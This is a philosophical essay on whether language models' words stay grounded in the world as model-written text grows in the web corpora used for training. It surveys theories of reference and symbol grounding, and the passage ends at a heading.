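# What Happens to Grounding When AI-Written Text Becomes Most of the Written Record

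## What does it mean for a model's words to be grounded?

Grounding, in philosophy and artificial intelligence research, is whatever connects words to the things they are about. For most of the history of writing, people made that connection by seeing an eclipse, weighing a sample or questioning a witness, and then writing down the result. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned their words from what those people wrote. Since late 2022, the models have added a great deal of text to the written record, and developers now train new models partly on the output of older ones.

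Suppose a field biologist catches a frog that matches no known species. She measures it at 24 millimetres, records its call, puts the body in a museum jar and publishes a description with a new name. Language models then produce a thousand web pages about the frog, including species lists, travel guides and homework help, without anyone examining the animal again. Most of the pages repeat the 24 millimetres, some round it, and a few change it to 42. A developer trains a new model on the biologist's description, the thousand pages and billions of other documents. When a user asks about the frog, the new model answers fluently and uses the name much as a herpetologist would.

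The model's name for the frog presumably leads back, through the thousand pages, to one jar in one museum, although the model has had no contact with the jar or the forest. Whether its statements about the frog are tied to the facts is a separate question. If the model gives the length as 24 millimetres, the number came from the biologist's calipers through texts that nobody checked. If it gives 42, the name may still refer to the right animal, but the figure has lost its connection to any measurement.

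### How a model learns from text

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Its developers assemble a collection of texts, called a corpus, and a program splits it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that opens "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right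 answers.

In training, the right answer is the next token on the page, whether or not what the page says is true. If a page gives a frog's length as 42 millimetres, the training program rewards the model for predicting 42. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take the success of language models as proof that this kind of prediction needs no grounding, because the statistical structure of an enormous amount of human text is enough. Still, learning to predict text helps a model pick up facts. A model that has stored the frog's length will do better on the next page about the frog than one that has not. It will also have placed the frog's name near the names of other frogs, because a model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

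This first stage, pretraining, uses far more text than any later stage. Most companies keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the whole process for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that strengthens mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more tokens to accustom the model to long documents. Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates sample answers, learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and finally attempts tasks and receives a reward when the result is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used version of this last step, the reward reflects people's ratings. The later stages therefore add a judgment on the model's own output,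 which next-word prediction lacks, but by then the model has already learned nearly all its words and facts from the corpus.

### Common Crawl, and how model output gets back in

Most of that corpus comes from the web. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 76.1% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages into a free public archive since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that at least 64% of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Its main crawl engineer says the common claim that the archive covers the whole web is "absolutely not true" (Baack, 2024, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*). But nothing better is publicly available, so *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which estimates how much of the web is now written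 by models, uses Common Crawl to represent everything a crawler can reach.

A crawler copies whatever it finds at an address, whether a person or a model wrote it. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) announces a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Some of these will be old pages that the crawler had missed before. Once the thousand frog pages are online, a later crawl can copy them along with the biologist's description, and the archive may not mark which is which.

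Archived web pages are filtered before a model is trained on them. For Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, very short texts, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. If the thousand pages about the frog were near-verbatim copies of a description on the biologist's own site, this procedure would keep only one of them. That one might well not be hers, because the procedure keeps the most recently crawled document in each group of near-copies. However, language models seldom copy verbatim. They reword, and a program that searches for matching strings will treat most of a thousand rewordings as different documents.

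Quality filters do not reliably catch machine-made text either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense, into FineWeb, a public training corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, which is much cruder than a language model and picks each word based only on the last few. Two of the crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 maze pages, and a search of the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one of them. It contained a sentence placing the Red Sox "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. The filters did remove nearly all of the maze pages, but those pages were gibberish, and fluent machine-written text is presumably much harder for the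 same filters to catch.

Model output can also reach models by other routes. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes chatbots looking up web pages while they answer, so a page can shape an answer without entering a training corpus. Developers also put model-written text into training on purpose. A little over half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix come from sources that the team labels synthetic, meaning that a model produced or rewrote the text for training. Developers know where this text came from and can check it, but they probably don't know the origin of the frog pages.

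### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The worry that words might connect only to other words predates language models. Its standard statement is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with other unfamiliar strings, so looking them up becomes a "merry-go-round" that never reaches what anything means. The task would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though cryptologists have done something similar with dead languages by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language.

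Stevan Harnad aimed his symbol grounding argument at the artificial intelligence of the time, programs that combined symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Any meaning people read into the output was in the people. His remedy was to tie a basic stock of words to perception. A child who has seen horses learns which visual features reliably separate them from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" attaches to whatever has those features. The child learns "stripes" the same way. Other words can then be learned from definitions. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but has been told that it is a horse with stripes, could pick one out at first sight, because "zebra" inherits the grounding of the words that define it. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must learn by some other means before definitions can supply all the rest.

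The dictionary case still leaves room for text to help with grounding. Most of the biologist's readers have never seen her frog, but the words "small", "brown" and "frog" let them recognise one. The case challenges a learner that starts without any words learned through perception, and a model trained only on text appears to be such a learner.

Researchers disagree about whether language models' words are grounded. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models compute with vectors instead of the symbols older programs used. This alone seems to help little, since it only replaces symbols that relate to other symbols with numbers that relate to other numbers, but they argue that some models can still achieve grounding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding and that its surprising competence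 comes from regularities that language itself displays at very large scale.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults and children talking, with notes on what was going on around them. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the models started with no link between the "book" in the scene and the "book" in the conversation. The models learned to link them through next-word prediction alone. A book in the scene made the spoken word "book" more probable than a toy in the scene did, by more than simple co-occurrence could explain. The effect also appeared when images replaced the notes, but not in LSTMs, an older type of network. This is good evidence that prediction can build a link between two streams of input. It does not settle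 whether the streams connect to the world in the way Harnad wanted, since in the transcripts a human observer had already put the scene into words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read.

### Two links that can break separately

Coelho Mollo and Millière find five notions of grounding in the literature, which writers often conflate. Grounding can mean a word's connection to a thing in the world, to a sensory image, to other words, to another speaker's understanding, or to an entry in a store of information.

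Referential grounding is the link that makes a word stand for a particular thing or kind, as "Peano" stands for one Italian mathematician. Philosophers disagree about what creates this link; on causal theories of reference, it is a chain of use that leads back to an original naming. Evidential grounding is the link that makes a statement carry information about the world, through observation, measurement, proof, or a report that rests on one of these. One way to test for it is to ask whether the statement would have changed if the facts had been different. Suppose a biologist measures a small brown frog and writes that it is 24 millimetres long. If the frog had measured 30 millimetres, she would have written 30, and a page that faithfully copied her would give 30 as well. That page carries information about the frog even if its author, human or machine, never saw one. A model that answers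 24 because small brown frogs are often about that size is right, but it would have answered 24 whatever this frog's length, so its answer carries no information about this frog in particular.

Evidential grounding therefore requires more than what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic grounding, which is a link to a store of information. If somebody fills a database with frog lengths from pages that nobody checked, a chatbot that consults the database has epistemic grounding, but the 42 may still be in there.

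Either link can fail while the other holds. Suppose a model writes that Giuseppe Peano spent his career at the University of Naples. He spent it in Turin. The name does its job perfectly well, and has to, because the sentence is false only if it is about Peano. What has failed is the evidence: no record of his life stands behind the claim. Now suppose a model cites a 2014 paper, complete with title, journal and page numbers, in which physicists measured the speed of sound in dry air at 20 °C as about 343 metres per second. The figure is correct, and it reached the model through texts that do rest on measurements. But there is no such paper. The title refers to nothing, although the finding under it has excellent evidence. (The evidence covers the speed of sound only. That these physicists measured it in 2014 is an invention.)

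A reader who sees one of these sentences on its own may not be able to tell which link has broken. The remedies also differ, since the reader needs a biography for Peano but only a search of the journal's contents page for the missing paper.

### A smaller share or a smaller amount

People who worry about AI-written text often say that human writing is shrinking, which can mean that its share of all text is falling or that people are writing less. If models add 9,000 documents to an archive of 1,000 written by people, the human share falls from 100% to 10%, but the amount of human text stays the same. In another archive, people write half as much this year as last because chatbots now answer the questions they used to discuss in public. This drop would have happened even if models had published nothing.

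The share of human-written pages in Common Crawl's archive can fall even if their number doesn't. Its monthly crawls in 2026 have stayed at roughly 2.0 to 2.3 billion pages, so a lower share of human pages in a crawl also means fewer of them. But the organisation only adds to the full archive and does not rewrite old files, so a page captured in 2015 stays there however many machine-written pages arrive later. Developers choose what to draw from the archive and can take more from the early years, although those years don't help with recent events.

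In the frog example, the thousand pages reduce the biologist's share of the text about the frog to about 0.1 per cent, but her description and the jar are still there. How much harm the smaller share does depends on the learner. A learner that relies on how often a claim appears is vulnerable to the change, while one that can recognise the original and give it more weight depends mainly on the original still being there. Share and amount also matter for model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when successive models train on one another's output, because the effect depends on whether new text replaces the old or is added to it.

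Human authorship is only a rough proxy for contact with the facts. Plenty of people copy without checking, and a model with access to a thermometer can record a reading. If the biologist went back to the forest and measured ten more frogs, her new paper would barely change the share of frog pages written by humans, but it would raise the number of measurements behind those pages from one to eleven.

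## Do language models inherit meaning from the people who wrote their training text?

The idea that a model's name for the biologist's frog leads back to one jar comes from a theory of reference that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Their theory was about human speakers, who also haven't seen most of the things they talk about. Philosophers disagree about whether it covers language models.

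### Names, chains and experts

Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name gets its reference from its history. Somebody first names a person or thing, which he called a baptism, and others pick up the name and pass it on. A later speaker who uses the name refers to the person or thing at the start of this chain, even if the speaker is badly misinformed about it. On an older view, the name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer.

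*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates this with Luke, a logic student who reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke had never heard of Peano before, so his only substantial belief about Peano describes Gödel instead. If Luke now texts a friend that Peano proved the theorem, his message is false. It would be true if "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, so the name must refer to Peano.

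Putnam made the same point about words for natural kinds. He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ, which nobody could tell from H2O without modern chemistry. Before that chemistry existed, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour, in which ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell some kinds of things apart. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still means beeches when that person says it.

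In Kripke's chain, whoever learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. This condition becomes important when the learner is a machine. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet the condition, so their use of the name refers to the aardvark.

### From Luke to a language model

Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks exactly like Luke's sentence about Peano. The trail has no meaning of its own, although a passer-by could read one into it. Mandelkern and Linzen, who adapt this case from Putnam, ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or more like Luke's message. Sceptics compare it to the trail, because a model receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply with an argument that runs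 roughly as follows:

1. A word has a history of use that connects it to a particular person, thing or kind.
2. That history fixes what the word refers to, whatever the speaker believes, has experienced or can recognise.
3. The text that a model learns from consists of words with such histories.
4. A model's words may therefore refer to the same things, provided that the model belongs to the community that has been using them.

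The cases of Luke and Twin Earth support the claim that history fixes reference. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that a single baptism is an idealisation, since real words often have diffuse origins. Their point about training text answers the sceptics. Luke can no more inspect the history of the string "Peano" than a model can, and he would trace it to the wrong man.

The condition about community is the least secure part of the argument. The evidence for it is that models seem to use language in ordinary ways and that people converse with them, which makes models more like Luke than like the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen treat this only as initial evidence, and they "make no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. They claim to have undermined one argument against reference, which starts from the fact that a model's input is only text. They also leave open whether a model itself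 refers to anything, as a speaker does, or only its words do.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the sceptics' best-known case in 2020. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may be fluent, but it does not seem to mean anything by them.

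Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked for something like instructions for building a coconut catapult. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea recounts another of their tests, in which a bear attacks and the octopus is no help. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the castaways might never notice the switch. Even then, the messages seem to have no meaning of their own.

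However, the octopus case conflates what the octopus knows with what its signals refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that Bender and Koller mainly argued that a system cannot learn how words relate to meanings from the words alone. They did not directly consider whether such a system could still produce meaningful words. The octopus may know nothing about coconuts, but people had long used the signal for "coconut" before the octopus picked it up. Similarly, Luke can refer to Peano even though he knows next to nothing about him.

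Mandelkern and Linzen offer a counterpart to the octopus, a man named Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves, which he gradually learns to use to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that when Izzy writes about Peano, he refers to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and readers may accept that he refers to Peano because they assume he has intentions. If so, his case is weaker evidence that language models can refer than it first appears.

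### Is a history enough?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against the claim that a word's history fixes its reference. He starts from the idea that an explanation has to cite a difference. Suppose John has paresis, which develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan do not. We can explain this by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, we can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not to XYZ by saying that H2O was present throughout the word's history and XYZ was not.

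Ostertag then asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Water contains oxygen, so oxygen was present whenever anyone on Earth pointed at water. The word's history connects it to both, so that history does not explain why the word refers to only one of them.

Deferring to chemists, who distinguish the two substances, would solve the problem only if speakers deferred to the right class of expert uses, because chemists' own use of "water" varies. They ask for a glass of drinking water, which is not pure H2O. In the laboratory, a chemist who wants warm water for a bath to heat a reaction will accept the usual mix of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment will not. Ostertag doubts that a theory without beliefs or intentions can explain how speakers pick out the right uses.

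Ostertag considers the reply that Mandelkern and Linzen never promised to answer the question about oxygen, and that they need only explain why "water" refers to H2O, without ruling out every other candidate. He answers that once everybody knows the word's history also leads back to oxygen, pointing to that history no longer explains anything.

This is a good objection to the idea that reference depends only on history. It is less clearly an objection to the idea that language models can refer, because it applies just as much to human speakers. When parents name a baby, the baby's left arm is there too, but the name does not refer to the arm. Something the parents do or think settles what the name refers to, and people who learn the name later do not have to settle it again. A model might inherit the name's reference in the same way.

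On Kripke's view, though, later speakers have to intend to keep the reference they were given, and Ostertag regards that intention as part of what makes their words refer. He concludes that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deference to earlier users, nothing in principle prevents the models' words from referring. But he doubts that either condition holds.

### Which bat?

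Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot have the intentions that meaning requires. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said is false. Her intention determined which sense of "bat" applied, even though her listeners understood the word in the other sense, which would have made the sentence true.

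They extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could mean different things under different conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a shoe in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. The speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, and it need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which leads her to speak.

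According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models lack even this. A program splits text into tokens by frequency, regardless of which pieces carry meaning. The token for "bat" gets the same number and the same vector whether it means the animal or the club. The same type of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its operation marks the tokens as language. Training also adjusts the model to predict tokens rather than to communicate with anyone.

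The claim about vectors holds only for the first step of processing. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", in which "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. They cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, by Andy Coenen and colleagues. Once BERT has processed the surrounding words, its vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for the different senses. A model therefore distinguishes the senses internally, and the distinction affects what it writes next. This does not prove that the model intends one of them, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye set a fairly modest standard for an unconscious intention, which requires an internal state that stands for the right thing and explains the output. That leaves their original question of whether a cluster of vectors stands for an animal or only for a pattern of neighbouring words.

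Their account also allows a speaker to pass on meaning without fully grasping it. If Sita only overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, and later reports that someone said so, the original speaker's intention fixes what her report means, even if she doesn't know which kind of bat it was. A model might nearly always be in this position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that Sita defers to the earlier speaker and a model cannot. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a very weak kind of deference, an implicit intention to use words as one's community does. They leave open whether models have this intention, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who use names successfully without being able to explain what reference is.

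Other philosophers don't require this intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name in an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If one famous boxer is the main source of the information associated with that name, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This counts against using one main source per name, but it is less of a problem if the source depends on the context, as it does when people talk about two Muhammads.

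Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to copying devices, whose output has meaning because their input did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since the copier preserves what she wrote, but deny that models preserve meaning in this way. They imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If text in that language had the same statistics as English text, they argue, a model trained on it would end up with exactly the same parameters as one trained on English, so a model's output cannot be sensitive to what its training text means.

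Twin Earth has the same structure, however. Two speakers there share all their beliefs about "water", yet the word refers to a different liquid for each. On Kripke's and Putnam's view, two identical models could likewise refer to different things if their training texts had different histories. The imagined language is therefore a problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who rely on the model being sensitive to whether the text is intelligible, but much less of one for Mandelkern and Linzen. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasoning, a model that repeats the biologist's sentence word for word, as a photocopier would, presumably does pass on her meaning, so the dispute is about new sentences.

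Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people can learn from chatbots. On their account, readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it and supply a meaning themselves, which the two call ersatz meaning. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes sense of the answer, and may gain knowledge from it. So even on this view, a model-written page about the frog can inform or mislead its readers.

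Other positions fall in between. Steffen Koch argues, following Kripke, that names in model output refer because chains of human communication extend to them. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim about the chains but holds that the output can still have meaning and truth-value. It treats the reference as derivative and connects it with design intention.

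### Names and other words

Peano, water and elms are convenient examples because the argument from history covers only proper names and words for natural kinds, as Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models*. It is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to in the world. What "here" and "now" refer to depends on where and when the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. Some descriptions do not seem to match the world in any simple way. If John and James chase each other, James may do it skilfully and John unskilfully, although one event cannot be both skilful and unskilful.

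For names and words for kinds of things, they first call the argument valid and give a reason to want its conclusion to be true. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, the statement is not false until a reader interprets it. Checking model output against the facts would then become a dispute over how to interpret it.

But Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in people's minds, and they argue that people refer to things but words do not. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of the same marks, and the difference lies in what the reader assumes about where the marks came from. They also ask what anybody could learn from a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and consider the answer obvious. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that the model's words would not refer,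 as their argument predicts, because ant trails, unlike the text of Wikipedia, have no history of use.

The argument is limited in scope, but this weakens it only a little. A single name that refers is enough to refute the claim that a text-only learner's words can never refer. Much of the factual record also concerns people, places, species and substances, where the argument applies best. Baggio and Murphy themselves propose that a model's summary of physics papers is *about* electrons, because "electron" names electrons in human language, even though the model cannot refer to them. If so, a reader could still judge the summary true or false.

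### Information that training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories of how brain states can represent things, rather than testing for membership of a community. They require a state to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected for carrying that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But smoke does not represent fire, since it cannot be wrong about it. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain also carry information about edges in the scene, and evolution selected them for doing so, which gives them a function. A neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at that function, and so can be said to misrepresent the scene.

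Human writing is supposed to supply the information, because people write about a world they perceive and act in, and the patterns in their text partly reflect that world. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a model's link to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their words still refer to it, because they learned them from others. A model adds one more step to this chain of testimony.

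Selection is harder to find, because next-word prediction does not reward truth as such. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on human feedback. When people rate answers for truthfulness, training strengthens the internal states that help produce true ones. Producing true statements then becomes part of the model's function, and a false statement counts as a failure to represent the world correctly. In a 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière add more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the positions on the board and affect the moves the models produce.

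On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that takes in pixels may still learn only patterns of pixels. To be grounded, it needs a history in which representing the world correctly made a difference.

One weakness is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all believe that the frog measures 42 millimetres, they will reward the model for saying 42. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly answer this by arguing that a function can exist without being fulfilled reliably. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack, and their alarm states still represent predators. But this assumes that the model's function is to give true answers. Someone could equally describe the training as selection for answers that raters approve of. The two descriptions favour different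 answers exactly when raters are wrong, so the case for grounding looks better when a measurement or a calculation decides the reward.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes the more limited claim that models may have a derivative form of reference, mediated by language and stored numerically in their parameters and internal states.

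### Meaning as a place in a network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models can capture much of meaning without any link to the things words refer to. They rely on conceptual-role theories, which hold that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. anotherpanacea explains the idea with the octopus. If the octopus has learned how "big" relates to "small" and "safe" to "dangerous", it could at least recommend a smaller coconut, or ask about the bear's colour before advising the castaway to climb a tree.

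There is good evidence that models learn a great deal of structure from text. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, a few colour words with their red-green-blue screen codes. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words. Other researchers recovered the approximate locations of cities from models' internal vectors. In both cases, relations among the words matched relations among the colours or places.

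But the structure of a network of concepts does not by itself determine what the concepts refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that structural matches are easy to find and that many different networks are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to connect it to this world rather than another. They allow that words like "and" and "or" may be an exception, because their logical role may be all the meaning they have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject even this exception. An electrical circuit can have the same pattern as "and", with an output that is on only when both inputs are on, yet nobody takes the circuit to mean "and". The problem is clearer with names. If everything a model had learned about one species of frog also fitted another, the concept's role could not settle which species the name stood for, but the preserved museum specimen that serves as the reference for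 the name could.

### Grounding as a human delivery

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around Harnad's problem of connecting symbols to things rather than solve it. People connect words to the world through perception, action and giving reasons, and models use the text that results. Any grounding is therefore "human-delivered", and models can "only subtract from it" by producing false or unsupported statements. Floridi and colleagues argue that even if some state inside a model tracks the world, it depends on links that people made, so the model inherits grounding without possessing it.

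They express this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by the arrows between their parts. In their diagram, one route leads from a person's question through reliable human-written content to a set of propositions, H. Another leads from the question through a model to the set of propositions that a reader takes from its answer, A. The answer is sound if every proposition in A is also in H, or A ⊆ H. Suppose H contains the propositions that photosynthesis needs light, carbon dioxide and water. An answer that mentions only light and carbon dioxide is sound but incomplete, while one that adds soil is a hallucination because that proposition is not in H. The diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world and has no equivalent for models.

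The test measures agreement with the sources, not truth. Floridi and colleagues count it as a failure when a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about Python code, because Klarna's documents do not cover programming. A model that repeats a mistake in H passes the test. These definitions do not allow a model to add anything to H, so the framework alone does not show that models can only subtract from human grounding.

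That conclusion rests on the philosophical argument about experience, which sets a demanding standard. Floridi and colleagues say that cameras and robots still only process representations, and they treat the output of a model's tools as more content. But if a model logs a thermometer reading that no person ever sees, it is odd to say that a human supplied the number, even if humans built the thermometer. Coelho Mollo and Millière would also answer that dependence on other people explains how a representation gets its meaning, and does not show that it has none. If it did, most people could not talk about uranium, because they rely on experts to identify it.

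Floridi and colleagues' diagram has no arrow from a model's answers back to the content on which later models train. It describes models that learn from people, and so do nearly all the examples in this debate. The accounts make grounding depend on different things:

| Account | What grounding depends on | Do models' words have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke | A chain of use back to a naming, with an intention at each link to keep the reference | Only if models can have the intention |
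| Putnam | The community's history with the thing, and deference to experts | Only if models count as members who defer |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A chain of use, and membership of the community that shares it | Possibly; the community condition is open |
| Cappelen and Dever | Information: the main causal source of what the system received with the name | Yes, in at least some cases |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The speaker's intentions, together with the community's conventions | No; readers supply the meaning |
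| Baggio and Murphy | Conceptual structure in the mind, and a speaker's intentions | No, but the output can be about things |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the world, and selection for carrying it | Yes, at least after suitable fine-tuning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Conceptual structure: relations among internal representations | In part, without links to referents |
| Floridi and colleagues | Direct experience of the world, and a community that gives and asks for reasons | No; they borrow it from human text |

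## Does a word keep its referent when machines learn it from other machines?

Suppose that a model learns the frog's name from pages an earlier model wrote, and a third model learns it from pages the second one wrote. The philosophers whose work comes closest to this case set it aside. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, assume that people wrote the training text and note only in passing that real corpora probably contain some machine-generated text. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also treats training corpora as the work of human language users. The verdicts below on machine-to-machine cases are therefore inferences from their accounts to a record written mostly by models, and these philosophers have not drawn them themselves.

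### What each link has to do

Kripke's chain can have any number of links, as long as each new speaker intends to keep the name's reference. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, points out that Kripke requires this intention only when a speaker learns the name, not at every use, as readers often assume. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, drops the intention and treats borrowing a name as a largely unconscious process. The speaker's ability to use the name only has to derive from the people who introduced it, even if she doesn't know whom she got the name from or that she borrowed it.

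Koch assumes that models have no intentions, and asks why Kripke requires speakers who learn a name to intend to keep its reference. TheVIP of this requirement is to exclude cases like that of the aardvark named Napoleon. People can reuse a name this way, so something has to tie their later use of it to the earlier one, and an intention can do this. Developers build a model to go on using words as its training texts use them, and Koch argues that this design serves the same purpose as the intention during training. Afterwards, a name keeps its reference unless its user forms a contrary intention, which a system that cannot form intentions will never do.

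The philosopher Mitchell Green objected that models process words as vectors and cannot see a red beach ball, so they hardly use words in just the way people do. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he meant only that developers design models to continue existing uses, by whatever mechanism. This is a fair answer to Green, but the design rules out only deliberate departures from existing uses. A model could still confuse two frogs with similar names, and if usage in the training text has already shifted, a model that imitates the text well will reproduce the shift.

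If Koch is right about one model, his argument extends to a series of them. The names in the biologist's text refer. A model trained on that text produces pages in which the names still refer, and the next model can inherit reference from those pages in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on what fraction of a corpus people wrote, only on an initial naming and an unbroken chain of uses leading back to it.

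Suppose instead that a link needs a real intention and that models cannot have one. Then someone who learns the frog's name from a model-written page has not received it from a speaker. She can still intend to use the name as other people do, and if herpetologists use it, she will refer to the same frog they do. On this stricter reading, the human share of the written record matters mainly for names that people meet only in model output because nobody passes them on any more.

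Lederman and Mahowald argue that a copied word can keep its referent without anyone after the original author intending it to refer. In their example, a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The copies still refer to Shakespeare because they have the right causal connection to the original, and copies of those copies presumably would too. On their account, a sentence needs more than this to have meaning. If a program picks single words at random from a corpus, the words refer, but the strings they form mean nothing as sentences, even when one happens to look like good English. A language model's sentences can have meaning because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. So if successive models gradually lost the ability to write coherent sentences, the names in their output could still refer after the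 sentences had stopped meaning anything.

### Madagascar

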